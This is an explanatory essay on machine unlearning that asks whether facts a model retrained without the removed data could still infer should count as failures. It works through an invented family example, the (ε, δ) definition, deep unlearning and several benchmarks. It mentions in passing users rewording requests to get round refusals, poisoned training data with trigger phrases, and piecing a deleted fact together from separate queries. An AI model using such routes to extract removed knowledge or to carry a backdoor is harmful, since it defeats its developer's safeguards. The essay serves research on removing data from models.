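# Whether facts a never-trained model could infer should count as unlearning failures

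## Why a correct answer after unlearning can mean different things

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it no longer held some of the data or knowledge it acquired in training, such as personal records, copyrighted books or dangerous know-how. This is hard because a language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts a little with every passage of text. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that nobody can cleanly locate one training example among the weights and delete it, as one would delete a row from a database. A developer can instead delete the example from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Most unlearning methods therefore try to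 get a similar result more cheaply by altering the existing model.

The forget set is the training data, or the facts, that somebody wants removed from a model, and the retain set is the rest of the training data, which the model may keep. The original model has learned from both. Applying an unlearning method to the original model produces an unlearned model. A never-trained model, which papers often call the retrained model, is a separate model trained in the same way as the original but without the forget set.

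The oldest reason for wanting unlearning is data protection law. Article 17 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which Britain kept from European Union law, entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists freedom of expression, public health and the defence of legal claims among the exceptions to this right. People still debate whether the right applies to trained models at all, as Bogen and colleagues note, though much of the research assumes that it does. A report on the website of the European Data Protection Board, EDPB (2025), says that models often memorise their training data and describes the available removal techniques as early-stage academic research.

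Copyright is a second reason for unlearning. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning methods, cite lawsuits such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI* as grounds for removing protected works. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) also lists poisoned or unlawfully collected data as a reason. Developers may want to remove hazardous knowledge even if no one else asks them to, because they do not want the model to help build a weapon. They usually train models to refuse such requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusal. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, argue that a model whose weights lack the knowledge would be safe from these attacks.

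Whether it matters that a model can still infer a fact after unlearning depends on the purpose of the unlearning. Bogen and colleagues suggest that someone who objects to a company using her records without consent may have no complaint if a model infers something about her from data that other people gave freely. But a developer worried about weapons has good reason to care how much the model can still infer.

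### Four routes to the same answer

The usual way to check an unlearned model is to ask it questions about the forget set. According to *K-Bench* (2026), methods that change a model's weights rely on the assumption that its answers to held-out questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. On that assumption, a correct answer looks like a failure, but a model can reach one in at least four ways, and only one of them involves the data the developer set out to remove.

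Residual memorization is a trace of the forget set that is still in the unlearned model and would be absent from a never-trained model. Deeb and Roger offer a way to think about it. Suppose the World Health Organization dated from 1949 instead of 1948, and the developer had trained and then unlearned the model in that other world. If the method really removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. The mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is then zero, so someone who inspected the weights would learn nothing about which year is right. A trace can also persist in a model that answers wrongly. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared unlearned models with a population of never-trained ones and found that models with low accuracy on the forget set can still differ internally from the never-trained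 ones.

The retain set may also contain the fact. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, yet it can draw a recognisable one because people had licensed personal photographs taken at places like Disney World. One of the two tests in *MUSE* has this kind of overlap by design. The forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan-written wiki about them, so a model can learn much of the plot without training on the novels. *GROM* (2026), which still uses that test, describes the two sets as entangled for this reason.

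A model can also infer a fact from other knowledge, without having been trained on a statement of it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use the Weasley family from Harry Potter: a model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings but retain the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly. Inference can also draw on the user's question. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a user supplies a person's address and demographic details, and a model that has never seen her records combines those details with what it learned from similar people to reveal her state of health.

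Researchers already disagree about whether an unlearned model may still infer the forgotten facts. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) holds that forgetting must also cover inference from correlated facts. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that a model never trained on the forget set may still get some of its answers right because it generalizes, and that under the established definition of unlearning, an unlearned model should then get those answers right too.

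Finally, the model may guess the answer by luck. On a question with four options, blind guessing is right 25% of the time, which is the chance level. In practice, the distinction between guessing and inferring is not very clear. Deeb and Roger note that anyone with a basic sense of history can rule out that the World Health Organization was founded a million years ago, which narrows the possible dates without settling the answer. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may generate a particular number even after its developer has deleted every document containing it.

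A never-trained model has access to three of these routes: the second copy, the inference and the guess. It lacks only the memory.

### An invented family

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a language model on text that includes 200 documents, each stating one fact about a family, such as "Mara is Lena's mother". The developer must remove these documents and the facts in them. Other documents, which nobody has asked to remove, say that Mara is Ivo's mother and that Ivo and Lena are full siblings. Because full siblings share both parents, these two facts imply the deleted one. Many of the other deleted facts can be inferred from the remaining documents in a similar way.

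*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) formalises this kind of deduction as rules about fictitious families. Under one rule, if A is the mother of C, and C is the brother of B, then B is a child of A. This rule fits the example exactly, with Mara as A, Ivo as C and Lena as B.

The developer now writes one four-option question for each of the 200 facts. The original model scores 96%. A never-trained model, which was trained on everything except the 200 documents, scores 58%. A filtered model is one whose developer screened out a whole subject before training. One trained without any documents about these families scores 31%. Random guessing would score 25%.

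Suppose, as a simplification, that a model either has the answer to a question or guesses at random. Then 58% of 200 questions is 116 correct answers, of which about 28 are lucky guesses. The model cannot have memorized the other 88 from the forget set. It either deduced each one or learned it from a stray copy that the developer overlooked, such as an obituary naming Lena's mother, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. The same calculation for the filtered model leaves about 16 correct answers that are not luck. These must rest on general knowledge, such as that relatives often share a surname or that a mother must be older than her child.

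Deeb and Roger's two-worlds test does not settle how to classify the deductions, and they restrict it to facts that are practically impossible to guess. If Lena had a different mother, the documents about her full brother would be different too, and so would the weights of a model never trained on the deleted statement.

Now the developer tries three unlearning methods on the original model, producing models A, B and C, which score 61%, 27% and 82%. A reference is whatever we compare an unlearned model with. The table shows how many percentage points each score is from each of the three possible references.

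| Unlearned model | Score | Distance from never-trained model (58%) | Distance from filtered model (31%) | Distance from chance (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | +3 | +30 | +36 |
| B | 27% | −31 | −4 | +2 |
| C | 82% | +24 | +51 | +57 |

Model C fails on any of them. It answers 48 more questions correctly than the never-trained model. Leftover memory is the natural explanation, since both models had the same retained documents to reason from.

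Model A answers only six more questions correctly than the never-trained model. On a 200-question test, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the difference could easily be noise. If the never-trained model is the right reference, A is a success. But A also answers nearly twice as many questions correctly as the filtered model, and anyone who wanted these families removed from the model will say the method did not work.

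For model B the verdicts are reversed. Its score is indistinguishable from guessing, and a test of this size cannot tell it apart from the filtered model's score. But B gives 62 fewer correct answers than the never-trained model, so the method has destroyed or blocked deductions that a model trained without the 200 documents would make. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, count this as a fault, though some people would not. They object to treating a lower score as a better one, because a model that refuses every question about the forget set will score near zero while behaving quite unlike a never-trained model. B's score of 27% also does not show whether it still holds the facts about Ivo. If it does, a user could ask for them separately and complete the deduction themselves.

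Real experiments show much the same pattern. For its news test, *MUSE* fine-tuned (further trained) one model on a forget set and a retain set of BBC articles, and another on the retain set alone. It then asked both models about the forget set and scored how much the wording of each answer overlapped with the correct one, from 0 to 100. The model trained on both sets scored 63.9 and the never-trained model 33.1. On the Harry Potter test, the scores were 59.4 and 28.9. These are not percentages of correct answers, since a wrong answer in similar words gets some credit, but the never-trained models still scored well above zero.

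In the news test, the never-trained model scored 33.1 on the forget set. One unlearning method left its model at 54.6, another at 31.0, and two at zero. The models at zero also scored zero on the retain set, so they had lost far more than the forget set. The model at 31.0 came close to the never-trained model on the forget set, but its retain-set score had dropped to 27.3, against 55.0 for the never-trained model. An unlearned model can therefore score close to the reference on one set of questions and still be badly damaged on others.

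The gap between an original and a never-trained model can also disappear. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) ran the Harry Potter test on two newer base models, OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and found no significant difference between the original and never-trained versions in knowledge of the forget set. On that measure, the original model would match the never-trained one without any unlearning. The base models may already have been trained on the story before the experiment began.

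### What the dispute is about

In the invented case, the dispute over the 33 points between chance and 58% is about whether unlearning has failed when a model correctly produces a fact that a never-trained model could have inferred. The answer determines where to set the recovery threshold. Recovery means any correct production of a supposedly removed fact, and an unlearning attempt counts as a failure if recovery exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 35%, A fails and B passes, but the results are reversed under a rule that requires a score within five points of the never-trained model's.

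There are three main views of what unlearning should achieve. The first, defended by Yoon and colleagues, is that unlearning means removing only the influence of the forget set, so an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one never trained on that set. The second is that a fact has not been removed if the model's remaining facts still imply it. Success then requires what Wu and colleagues call deep unlearning, after which nobody can deduce the target fact from what the model keeps. The third is that the unlearned model should be compared with a model trained on nothing about the subject, or with an inability to give the answer. In the family example, these benchmarks are 31% and 25%, respectively.

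## The view that only the removed data's influence counts

The case for this view is clearest when someone objects only to the use of her records without her consent. A model never trained on those records could infer facts about her only from other people's data, on which she has no claim. A correct answer that such a model would also give is therefore not evidence that her records still influence the unlearned model.

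Triantafillou and colleagues make the point with a memorization score, which they take from earlier work. The score of a training example is the probability that a model gets it right after training on all the data, minus the probability after training on everything except that example. If someone has mislabelled a picture of a cat as a chair, only a model that trained on the picture is likely to call it a chair, so the score is high. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the score is close to zero, because a model can learn the same thing from the other cat pictures.

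We can do a similar subtraction for the invented family, taking out all 200 documents at once. The original model scores 96% and the never-trained model 58%, so the developer has to remove the 38-point difference, and the model may keep the rest. In some cases the developer need not do anything. Triantafillou and colleagues note that if the forget set contains only examples with very low memorization scores, the original model is already a good approximation of the never-trained one.

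### (ε, δ)-unlearning

The usual formal definition of unlearning borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation hardly depends on any one person's record. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) dates the first such definition to 2019, and Triantafillou and colleagues use a version from 2021.

It needs a few symbols. D is the full training data and S is the forget set, so D∖S (D without S) is the retain set. A is the training algorithm, which makes A(D) the original model and A(D∖S) a never-trained one. U is the unlearning algorithm. It takes the original model, the forget set and the training data, and returns the unlearned model U(A(D), S, D). R is any set of possible models or, strictly, of possible weights. The algorithm U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every choice of D, S and R,

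Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

and

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ.

Here Pr[… ∈ R] is the probability that a procedure produces a model belonging to R, and e is the constant, about 2.718. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small excess over that limit. If ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities are equal for every R, which is exact unlearning.

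The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the data differ from run to run, so a developer who trains twice on the same data gets two slightly different models. Two never-trained models would differ in the same way, so requiring an unlearned model to match one of them would make no sense. The inequalities instead compare how often each procedure produces models of a given kind.

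In the family example, let R be all models that score above 70% on the 200 questions, and suppose that 2% of never-trained models do. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, at most about 3.2% of unlearning runs may produce such a model. If R is instead all models that score below 35%, and never-trained models never score that low, at most 1% of unlearning runs may produce a model that does. The upper inequality therefore rules out methods that usually remove too little or too much. The lower inequality preserves abilities that only some never-trained models have. If 20% of them can deduce a particular fact, at least 17% of unlearned models must be able to deduce it too.

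Neither inequality refers to correct answers. Because both hold for every set of weights, they also cover whatever anyone does with the weights afterwards. If a little further training restores the family facts in the unlearned model but doesn't produce them in never-trained ones, that counts against the method, even if the unlearned model had answered nothing before. Yoon and colleagues recommend tests of this kind.

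Nobody can check the inequalities directly for a large language model. The guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies of each model. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) judged that infeasible for language models when they designed their own benchmark, *TOFU*. Yoon and colleagues accept other measures of closeness, in the weights or in behaviour, as long as the comparison is with a model retrained without the forget set or with a stand-in that the researchers name and justify.

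### Deleting data and enforcing a policy

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should use the word "unlearning" only for removing the influence of specified training data. The list of documents to remove defines the target, whether or not anyone can afford to train a model without them for comparison.

Other goals called forgetting depend on a policy, a decision about what the model should and should not do. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or much ordinary chemistry too. Someone who wants it to forget that Paris is the capital of France has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. The training data do not determine these choices. Yoon and colleagues think these goals are worthwhile,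 but they want researchers to call the methods refusal, suppression or editing, and to test each against its own aim. Triantafillou and colleagues make a related distinction, calling the removal of a forget set's influence "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for removing a whole concept.

On this view, a rule against inferring deleted facts is a policy too. Yoon and colleagues observe that even methods that map how facts imply one another must choose how far removal should spread. In the family example, a developer could block the deduction by removing either the fact that Mara is Ivo's mother or the fact that Ivo and Lena are siblings, and the 200 deleted documents give no reason to prefer one over the other.

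Many developers would reply that they care about disclosure, so unlearning has succeeded if users cannot get the content out of the model. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs. But a model's failure to produce the content on a fixed set of prompts shows little about how it would respond to others. The researchers cite experiments in which paraphrased questions, questions in another language or a small amount of further training brought supposedly forgotten content back. Even compressing the weights to a lower numerical precision has done so.

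### Skills that came from the removed data

A model can also use what it learned from the forget set without revealing the set's contents. Yoon and colleagues call this a derived capability, meaning an ability that plausibly comes from training on the forget set and extends beyond its examples.

The main example for this view concerns mathematical reasoning traces, the worked solutions that a language model writes out step by step. A developer trains a model on traces from another company's model without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics. Later the developer has to make the model unlearn the traces. The model can easily pass a test that repeats the questions from the traces by refusing to answer, even though it still has the skill it gained from them.

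Suppose the model solves 65% of problems it has never seen and a never-trained model would solve 40%. Under the never-trained standard, the unlearned model's score on these problems has to fall to about 40%, even though none of them are in the forget set. A method that preserved the extra 25 points might be very useful, but Yoon and colleagues would not call it unlearning. They admit that this is often uncomfortable, because the data a developer has to remove may also have made the model good.

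The reasoning case is a thought experiment, but poisoned data are a real counterpart. An attacker adds examples to the training data to make the model misbehave, for instance whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. The examples are removed to get rid of that behaviour, and it doesn't matter whether the model can recite them. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour, across several kinds of attack and model.

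Under this standard, an unlearned model may keep an inference only if a never-trained model would have had both the facts and the skill to make it. If the 200 deleted family documents taught the model how to reason about parents and siblings, a never-trained model would be worse at such deductions, even about other families. An unlearned model that still made them as well as before would be drawing on the forget set.

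### Why a score can be too low

If the never-trained model sets the standard, an unlearned model that does worse than it on the removed data is also in error. Researchers met this problem in image recognition before they tried unlearning on language models. In one test in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), a model retrained without 100 of its images still classified 71% of them correctly. A method called hiding made the model misclassify all 100, so anyone who only counted errors would have ranked it first. When the removed images made up an entire class, the retrained model misclassified all of them too, so an unlearned model should have done the same.

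A model that scores too low on the forget set has lost something its developer was entitled to keep. In *LoTUS*, Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) try to remove what an image classifier could learn only from the forget set, such as the fur pattern of one particular cat, while keeping what it learned from its training images in general, such as the body shape of cats. To decide when to stop, they measure how accurately the original model classifies images it has never seen, and aim for the same accuracy on the forget set. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, likewise train a classifier to treat forgotten images as it treats unseen images of the same classes. They object to methods that merely make the model misclassify the forgotten images, because a model that had never seen those images would not behave that way.

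Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, asked image generators that had never trained on Van Gogh's style to produce it. The generators consistently produced another style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds, even after retraining with different random seeds. Two unlearning methods had near-perfect scores on the usual test, in which a classifier checks whether an image still looks like a Van Gogh. But their images had no consistent style, or hardly any style at all, and looked little like those of the never-trained generators.

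An unnatural gap of this kind can reveal what the developer removed. *Eternal Sunshine* already included plots of this "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. In a language model, the risk comes from membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a text was in the training data, often from how well the model predicts it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model for medical diagnosis, where learning that a patient's record was in the training data would connect her with the disease. An attacker can pick out her record if the model predicts it abnormally well, but also if unlearning makes the model predict it abnormally badly.

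The privacy measure in *MUSE* detects both under-removal and over-removal. It records how well an attack separates forget-set articles from articles the model never saw, then takes the percentage difference from the never-trained model's result. A difference within 5% passes. In the news test, the model with a knowledge score of 31.0, close to the never-trained model's, was 108.1% off on this measure in the direction of over-removal. The attack could tell the forgotten articles from unseen ones almost perfectly.

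By the never-trained standard, then, model A passes the family test, while B has lost too much and C too little.

### How the benchmarks keep score

The common benchmarks apply this standard only in part, though *TOFU* comes closest. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all of these, then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, making a never-trained model takes little compute. The same base model is fine-tuned on only the remaining authors.

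The truth ratio for each question about a removed author is the average probability that the model gives to five wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right answer, with an adjustment for length. For example, the right answer to one question is that Carmen Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction, and a wrong answer is that she mainly writes romance. A ratio well below 1 means that the model gives the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong answers on average. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the never-trained model's by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the "forget quality". A high value means that the test detects no clear difference between the two sets of ratios, which counts as good forgetting.

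Maini and colleagues had a good reason to avoid a fixed target. Two never-trained models with different random seeds may give the same right answer different probabilities, so no single probability is correct. Zero would also be a poor target. Before Llama-2-7B had seen any of the invented authors, the wording of its answers already overlapped with the correct ones by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.98 after fine-tuning. Yet they label lower overlap and lower probability on the forget set as better in their plots of unlearning progress.

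Later work uses the benchmark in both ways. *TULIP* (2026) keeps the comparison with the never-trained model. *KUDA* (2026) instead aims for a truth ratio of about 1, at which the model assigns right and wrong answers equal probability. One of the benchmark's invented authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, was born in Kuwait City. If a never-trained model can guess his birthplace from his surname, its truth ratio on that question will be below 1. By *KUDA*'s target, an unlearned model that makes the same guess will then appear not to have forgotten the fact.

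Comparison with a never-trained model is not always a good test either. Cho and colleagues used a simple method to remove 1% of the *TOFU* data. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, on a logarithmic scale where zero is a perfect match with the never-trained model. Yet the model could still recite deleted answers word for word, such as the one saying that Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they replaced the paraphrased answers in the calculation with the original wording, forget quality fell to −31.05.

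FADE, a proposed broader measure, samples 100 answers per question from both the unlearned and the never-trained model, then measures the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. By this measure, many of the tested methods left the model further from the never-trained one than it had been before unlearning. If the never-trained model is the right reference, these methods made the model worse overall, even where their scores on the usual measures improved.

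Lee and colleagues start from the same ideal in *MUSE*: an unlearned model should score about the same as a never-trained one on any measure. Of their three measures of forgetting, only the privacy measure uses the never-trained model's score as the target. The other two measure how closely the model can continue passages from the forget set and how well it can answer questions about them, and a lower score is better on both. Lee and colleagues write that data owners expect a model to be "incapable of responding to questions about the forget set". Their own never-trained models do not meet this expectation, since they scored well above zero on those questions. These models' continuations also overlapped somewhat with the real text, scoring 20.8 out of 100 for news and 14.3 for Harry Potter. *EvoMU* (2026) still treats a lower knowledge score on this benchmark as better forgetting.

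*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses no never-trained model. It covers 200 famous people, including Stephen King, with 13,131 test questions on which a lower score is better. It supplies no forget set, because facts about such people appear in too many places in the training data for anyone to find them all. The never-trained standard is therefore little help with someone like King. But without a reference, the scores cannot separate memory from inference. One of the benchmark's attacks places background information about the person before the question, and a model could sometimes work out the answer from that alone. *RWKU* also counts it as success if the model predicts passages about the person much worse than unrelated passages, which would be a sign of over-removal under the privacy measure in *MUSE*. WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, also has no never-trained reference and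 treats lower accuracy as success. Yoon and colleagues conclude that both benchmarks measure suppression.

### A model that passes and still gives the answer

The main objection to this view is that a model can meet the standard and still tell users the fact. Model A answers 122 of the 200 family questions correctly. If a user asks for the name of Lena's mother, the model may well answer "Mara". Knowing that a never-trained model could have given the same answer is unlikely to reassure the family.

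Yoon and colleagues argue that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to answer a question if the retain set contains the same information, because it relies on data that the developer was allowed to use. They regard unlearning as a claim about the influence of one dataset, not a promise that the model will withhold a particular answer. If a model that has lost its evidence makes up a false answer, they similarly ask whether the never-trained model would do so too. A developer who wants the model to stay silent regardless is pursuing a policy, and should say so and test for silence.

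The family could also ask the developer to remove the documents about Ivo. If no other source implied the fact, a never-trained model could then no longer deduce who Lena's mother is, and an unlearned model would have to lose that ability too. But some of those documents may belong to people who are content to have them used, and the family may have no right to demand their removal.

This reply is convincing when the complaint is that data was used without permission, but weaker when the harm comes from the fact getting out. In the second case, Yoon and colleagues leave the family to rely on refusals and filters, yet their own argument against output tests is that suppression methods often fail when someone rephrases the question or trains the model a little further.

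## The view that a fact still derivable has not been removed

A person who asks a developer to remove a fact usually wants to stop other people from learning it. A stranger who gets the name of Lena's mother from the model cannot tell whether the model memorized it or inferred it, and has no reason to care. On this view, unlearning has failed if the deleted fact can still be inferred from the knowledge left in the model, whatever data that knowledge came from.

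An adversary may not need the model to do the reasoning. Wu and colleagues imagine a model that has lost the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. The adversary can ask about the father and the husband separately, then infer that Wyatt is Camila's child. A test limited to the question of who Camila's child is would not detect this.

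Some privacy rules similarly cover inferred information. Bogen and colleagues note that California's regulators treat information a business infers about a consumer as her personal information if the business uses it to build a profile of her. She then has rights over that information even if nobody collected it from her.

### Deductive closure and deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues make the idea precise with facts and rules. Let K be the set of facts that the model holds before unlearning, U the facts that the unlearning method removes, and R a set of rules for deriving facts from other facts. The deductive closure of a set of facts contains those facts and everything that the rules can derive from them. To build it, we apply every rule, add the conclusions to the set, and repeat until no rule yields anything new. A method deeply unlearns a target fact k if

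k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R),

where Ω(K∖U, R) is the deductive closure of the facts that remain. If the model has lost k itself but k is still in the closure, the unlearning is only superficial.

In the family example, let the target be "Mara's child is Lena". Suppose that the original model also holds three other facts: "Ivo's mother is Mara", "Mara's child is Ivo" and "Lena's brother is Ivo". Two of the rules that Wu and colleagues list apply here:

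- If C's mother is A, and B's brother is C, then A's child is B.
- If A's child is C, and B's brother is C, then A's child is B.

Each rule leads to the target when A is Mara, B is Lena and C is Ivo. If the developer deletes only the target, it can still be derived by either rule. Deleting "Ivo's mother is Mara" as well blocks the first rule, but the second still works because the model also has that relationship stated from Mara's side. To block both rules, the developer has to delete either "Lena's brother is Ivo", which both rules need, or both statements that connect Mara with Ivo.

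Each of these choices, together with the target, forms a minimal deep unlearning set, meaning that the model could again derive the target if the developer kept any fact in the set. One set here has two facts and the other has three. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts in their own data.

They score a method with two measures. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method has removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that set that the model still holds. Suppose a method removes the target and "Ivo's mother is Mara". It has removed half of the two-fact set and two thirds of the three-fact set, so its recall is 0.67. If the model also held 20 unrelated facts and lost three of them, it still holds 18 of the 21 facts outside the three-fact set, so its accuracy is 0.86. Both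 scores are fairly high, yet anyone can still deduce that Lena is Mara's child. This is possible whenever recall is below 1, because at least one route to the target remains open.

### Removing one fact at a time

Wu and colleagues tested unlearning on invented data, partly because real collections of facts have gaps. Some list country A as a neighbour of country B, for example, but not B as a neighbour of A. They created 100 fictitious people in four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules for deriving relationships. After fine-tuning four language models on these facts, they chose 55 relationships as targets and tried to remove each one separately.

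They used four methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to be worse at predicting the target text. Negative preference optimization does the same, but limits how far the model can drift from the original. The task vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the target and then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. A method called Who's Harry Potter also uses an overtrained copy, but adjusts next-word probabilities instead of the weights.

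Each method has a setting that increases both forgetting and damage. The table shows the average accuracy remaining once this setting was high enough to bring recall to at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
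| Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any of the models. Gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B gave the best result, but it still removed nearly a quarter of the model's other facts to unlearn one target. Removing only the target was much easier, and gradient ascent did so without a significant loss of accuracy. But deep unlearning of one fact could require removing more than ten facts. Most of the damage was to other family relationships, and the models retained biographical facts better.

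A recall threshold of 0.8 is also lenient, since it leaves the target deducible, and a real developer would usually need to remove more than one fact. However, the methods trained only on the target fact, so they could reach the supporting facts only by accident, when the damage spread from the target to its neighbours. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary methods do not achieve deep unlearning as a side effect. Researchers later studied whether a developer could achieve it by targeting the supporting facts directly.

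### When the remaining evidence is only probable

Strict rules of deduction work better for family relationships than for most other subjects. If someone oversees a company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions, she very likely runs the company, but that isn't certain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses this example to argue that a test should account for evidence of varying strength. The test should also account for the model's confidence in each fact.

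The researchers took 200 target facts for each of two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from a large public collection of facts based on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they looked for chains of up to three facts leading from the subject of each target to its object. They asked the model whether each candidate fact was true, allowing "yes", "no" or "unknown", and measured its uncertainty by the entropy of the three probabilities. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and about 1.58 bits if all three answers are equally likely. They added a fact to the graph of remaining knowledge if the model answered "yes" with an entropy of at most 1.

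A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then acted as a judge. It received the graph, with the uncertainty of each fact, and rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the target from the graph alone. The researchers read its reasoning in 50 cases and found no use of outside knowledge. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. Where they disagreed, the students had sometimes missed a path through a graph of 50 to 100 facts, and the judge had sometimes overlooked an inference that needed several steps.

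One target was the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's entropy on this fact from 0.252 to 1.127, so a direct test would count it as forgotten. But the model retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. Their entropies also rose, from 0.134 to 0.512 and from 0.110 to 0.441, but stayed well below the cut-off. The judge could still infer the target from these two facts. The inference is a good guess rather than a deduction, since an architect known for work with a property company need not have designed every building the company owns.

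To see how much direct tests overstate forgetting, the researchers calculated how far each method reduced the judge's rating, first with the target fact alone and then with the whole graph. In most comparisons the reduction was at least 20% smaller with the graph, and in more than half it was over 30% smaller. Some of the largest differences mean little because the method had hardly worked even on the direct test. On a scale where 1 means that the target can no longer be inferred at all, one version of negative preference optimization fell from 0.181 with the target fact alone to 0.010 with the graph, a drop of 94%. Another version of the same method on the same model is more informative. Its score fell from 0.690 to 0.585, a drop of 15%, while the model gave the same answers as before on 94% of neighbouring facts.

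### Two tests from 2026

In *GONE*, a benchmark built from public collections of facts, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) judge an unlearning method by the model's own answers. They train the model to forget using only direct questions about each target fact, then also test it with paraphrased questions, inverse questions that start from the answer, and questions that reach the target through a chain of two or three facts. The score is 1 minus the average overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, so a model that never produces any part of the right answer scores 1.

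On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, negative preference optimization scored 0.635 for forgetting on direct questions, but 0.406 on chained questions and 0.209 on inverse ones. A new method that trains the model to keep related facts while it forgets the target scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.725. Overlap with the correct answers on unrelated facts about the same subjects fell slightly, from 0.728 to 0.698. The new method came close to 1 on chained questions with a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, but that model had already scored 0.582 on them before unlearning. Because it was never good at these questions, its failure afterwards is weaker evidence of forgetting.

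A method can do well on this benchmark even if the supporting facts remain, because the model only has to stop reaching the answer when asked. A user who collected the premises one at a time, as in the example of Camila Flores, could still infer the answer.

Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the model's confidence to fall below a threshold for both the target and every known chain of facts that supports it. Weakening one fact in a chain is enough to break it. Their targets were the 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels with the most supporting chains, which makes them harder to remove than typical facts. The researchers tested five unlearning methods in three ways: removing only the targets, removing the targets and every supporting fact they could find, and removing the targets and just enough supporting facts to break every chain they had found. A score of 1 means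 all the supporting chains have been broken.

With gradient ascent on the model Gemma4-31B-Base, removing only the targets scored 0.552, and removing the supporting facts too scored 1.000. But the second model no longer matched the original's answer on any of the test questions about neighbouring facts, and its score on a set of reasoning tasks fell to zero. The selective approach avoided most of this damage but scored only 0.690. On Qwen3.5-27B, four of the five methods already scored about 0.8 when they removed only the targets. In that model, removing the target also removed much of the supporting knowledge. This effect disappeared with a lighter form of training that adjusts far fewer parameters, where the best score for removing only the targets was 0.109.

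Removing the supporting facts directly therefore works better than relying on the damage to spread to them, at least for a small number of targets. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of targets from 50 to 200, the average score under selective removal fell from 0.991 to 0.729. They suspect their search missed more of the chains supporting the additional targets.

### Why a perfectly retrained model can fail

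The never-trained model in the family example contains no trace of the 200 deleted documents, but it still fails this test. Its training data includes the documents about Ivo, and a user can deduce the target fact, who Lena's mother is, from the facts they state. An unlearning method therefore could not fix this by bringing the original model closer to the never-trained one.

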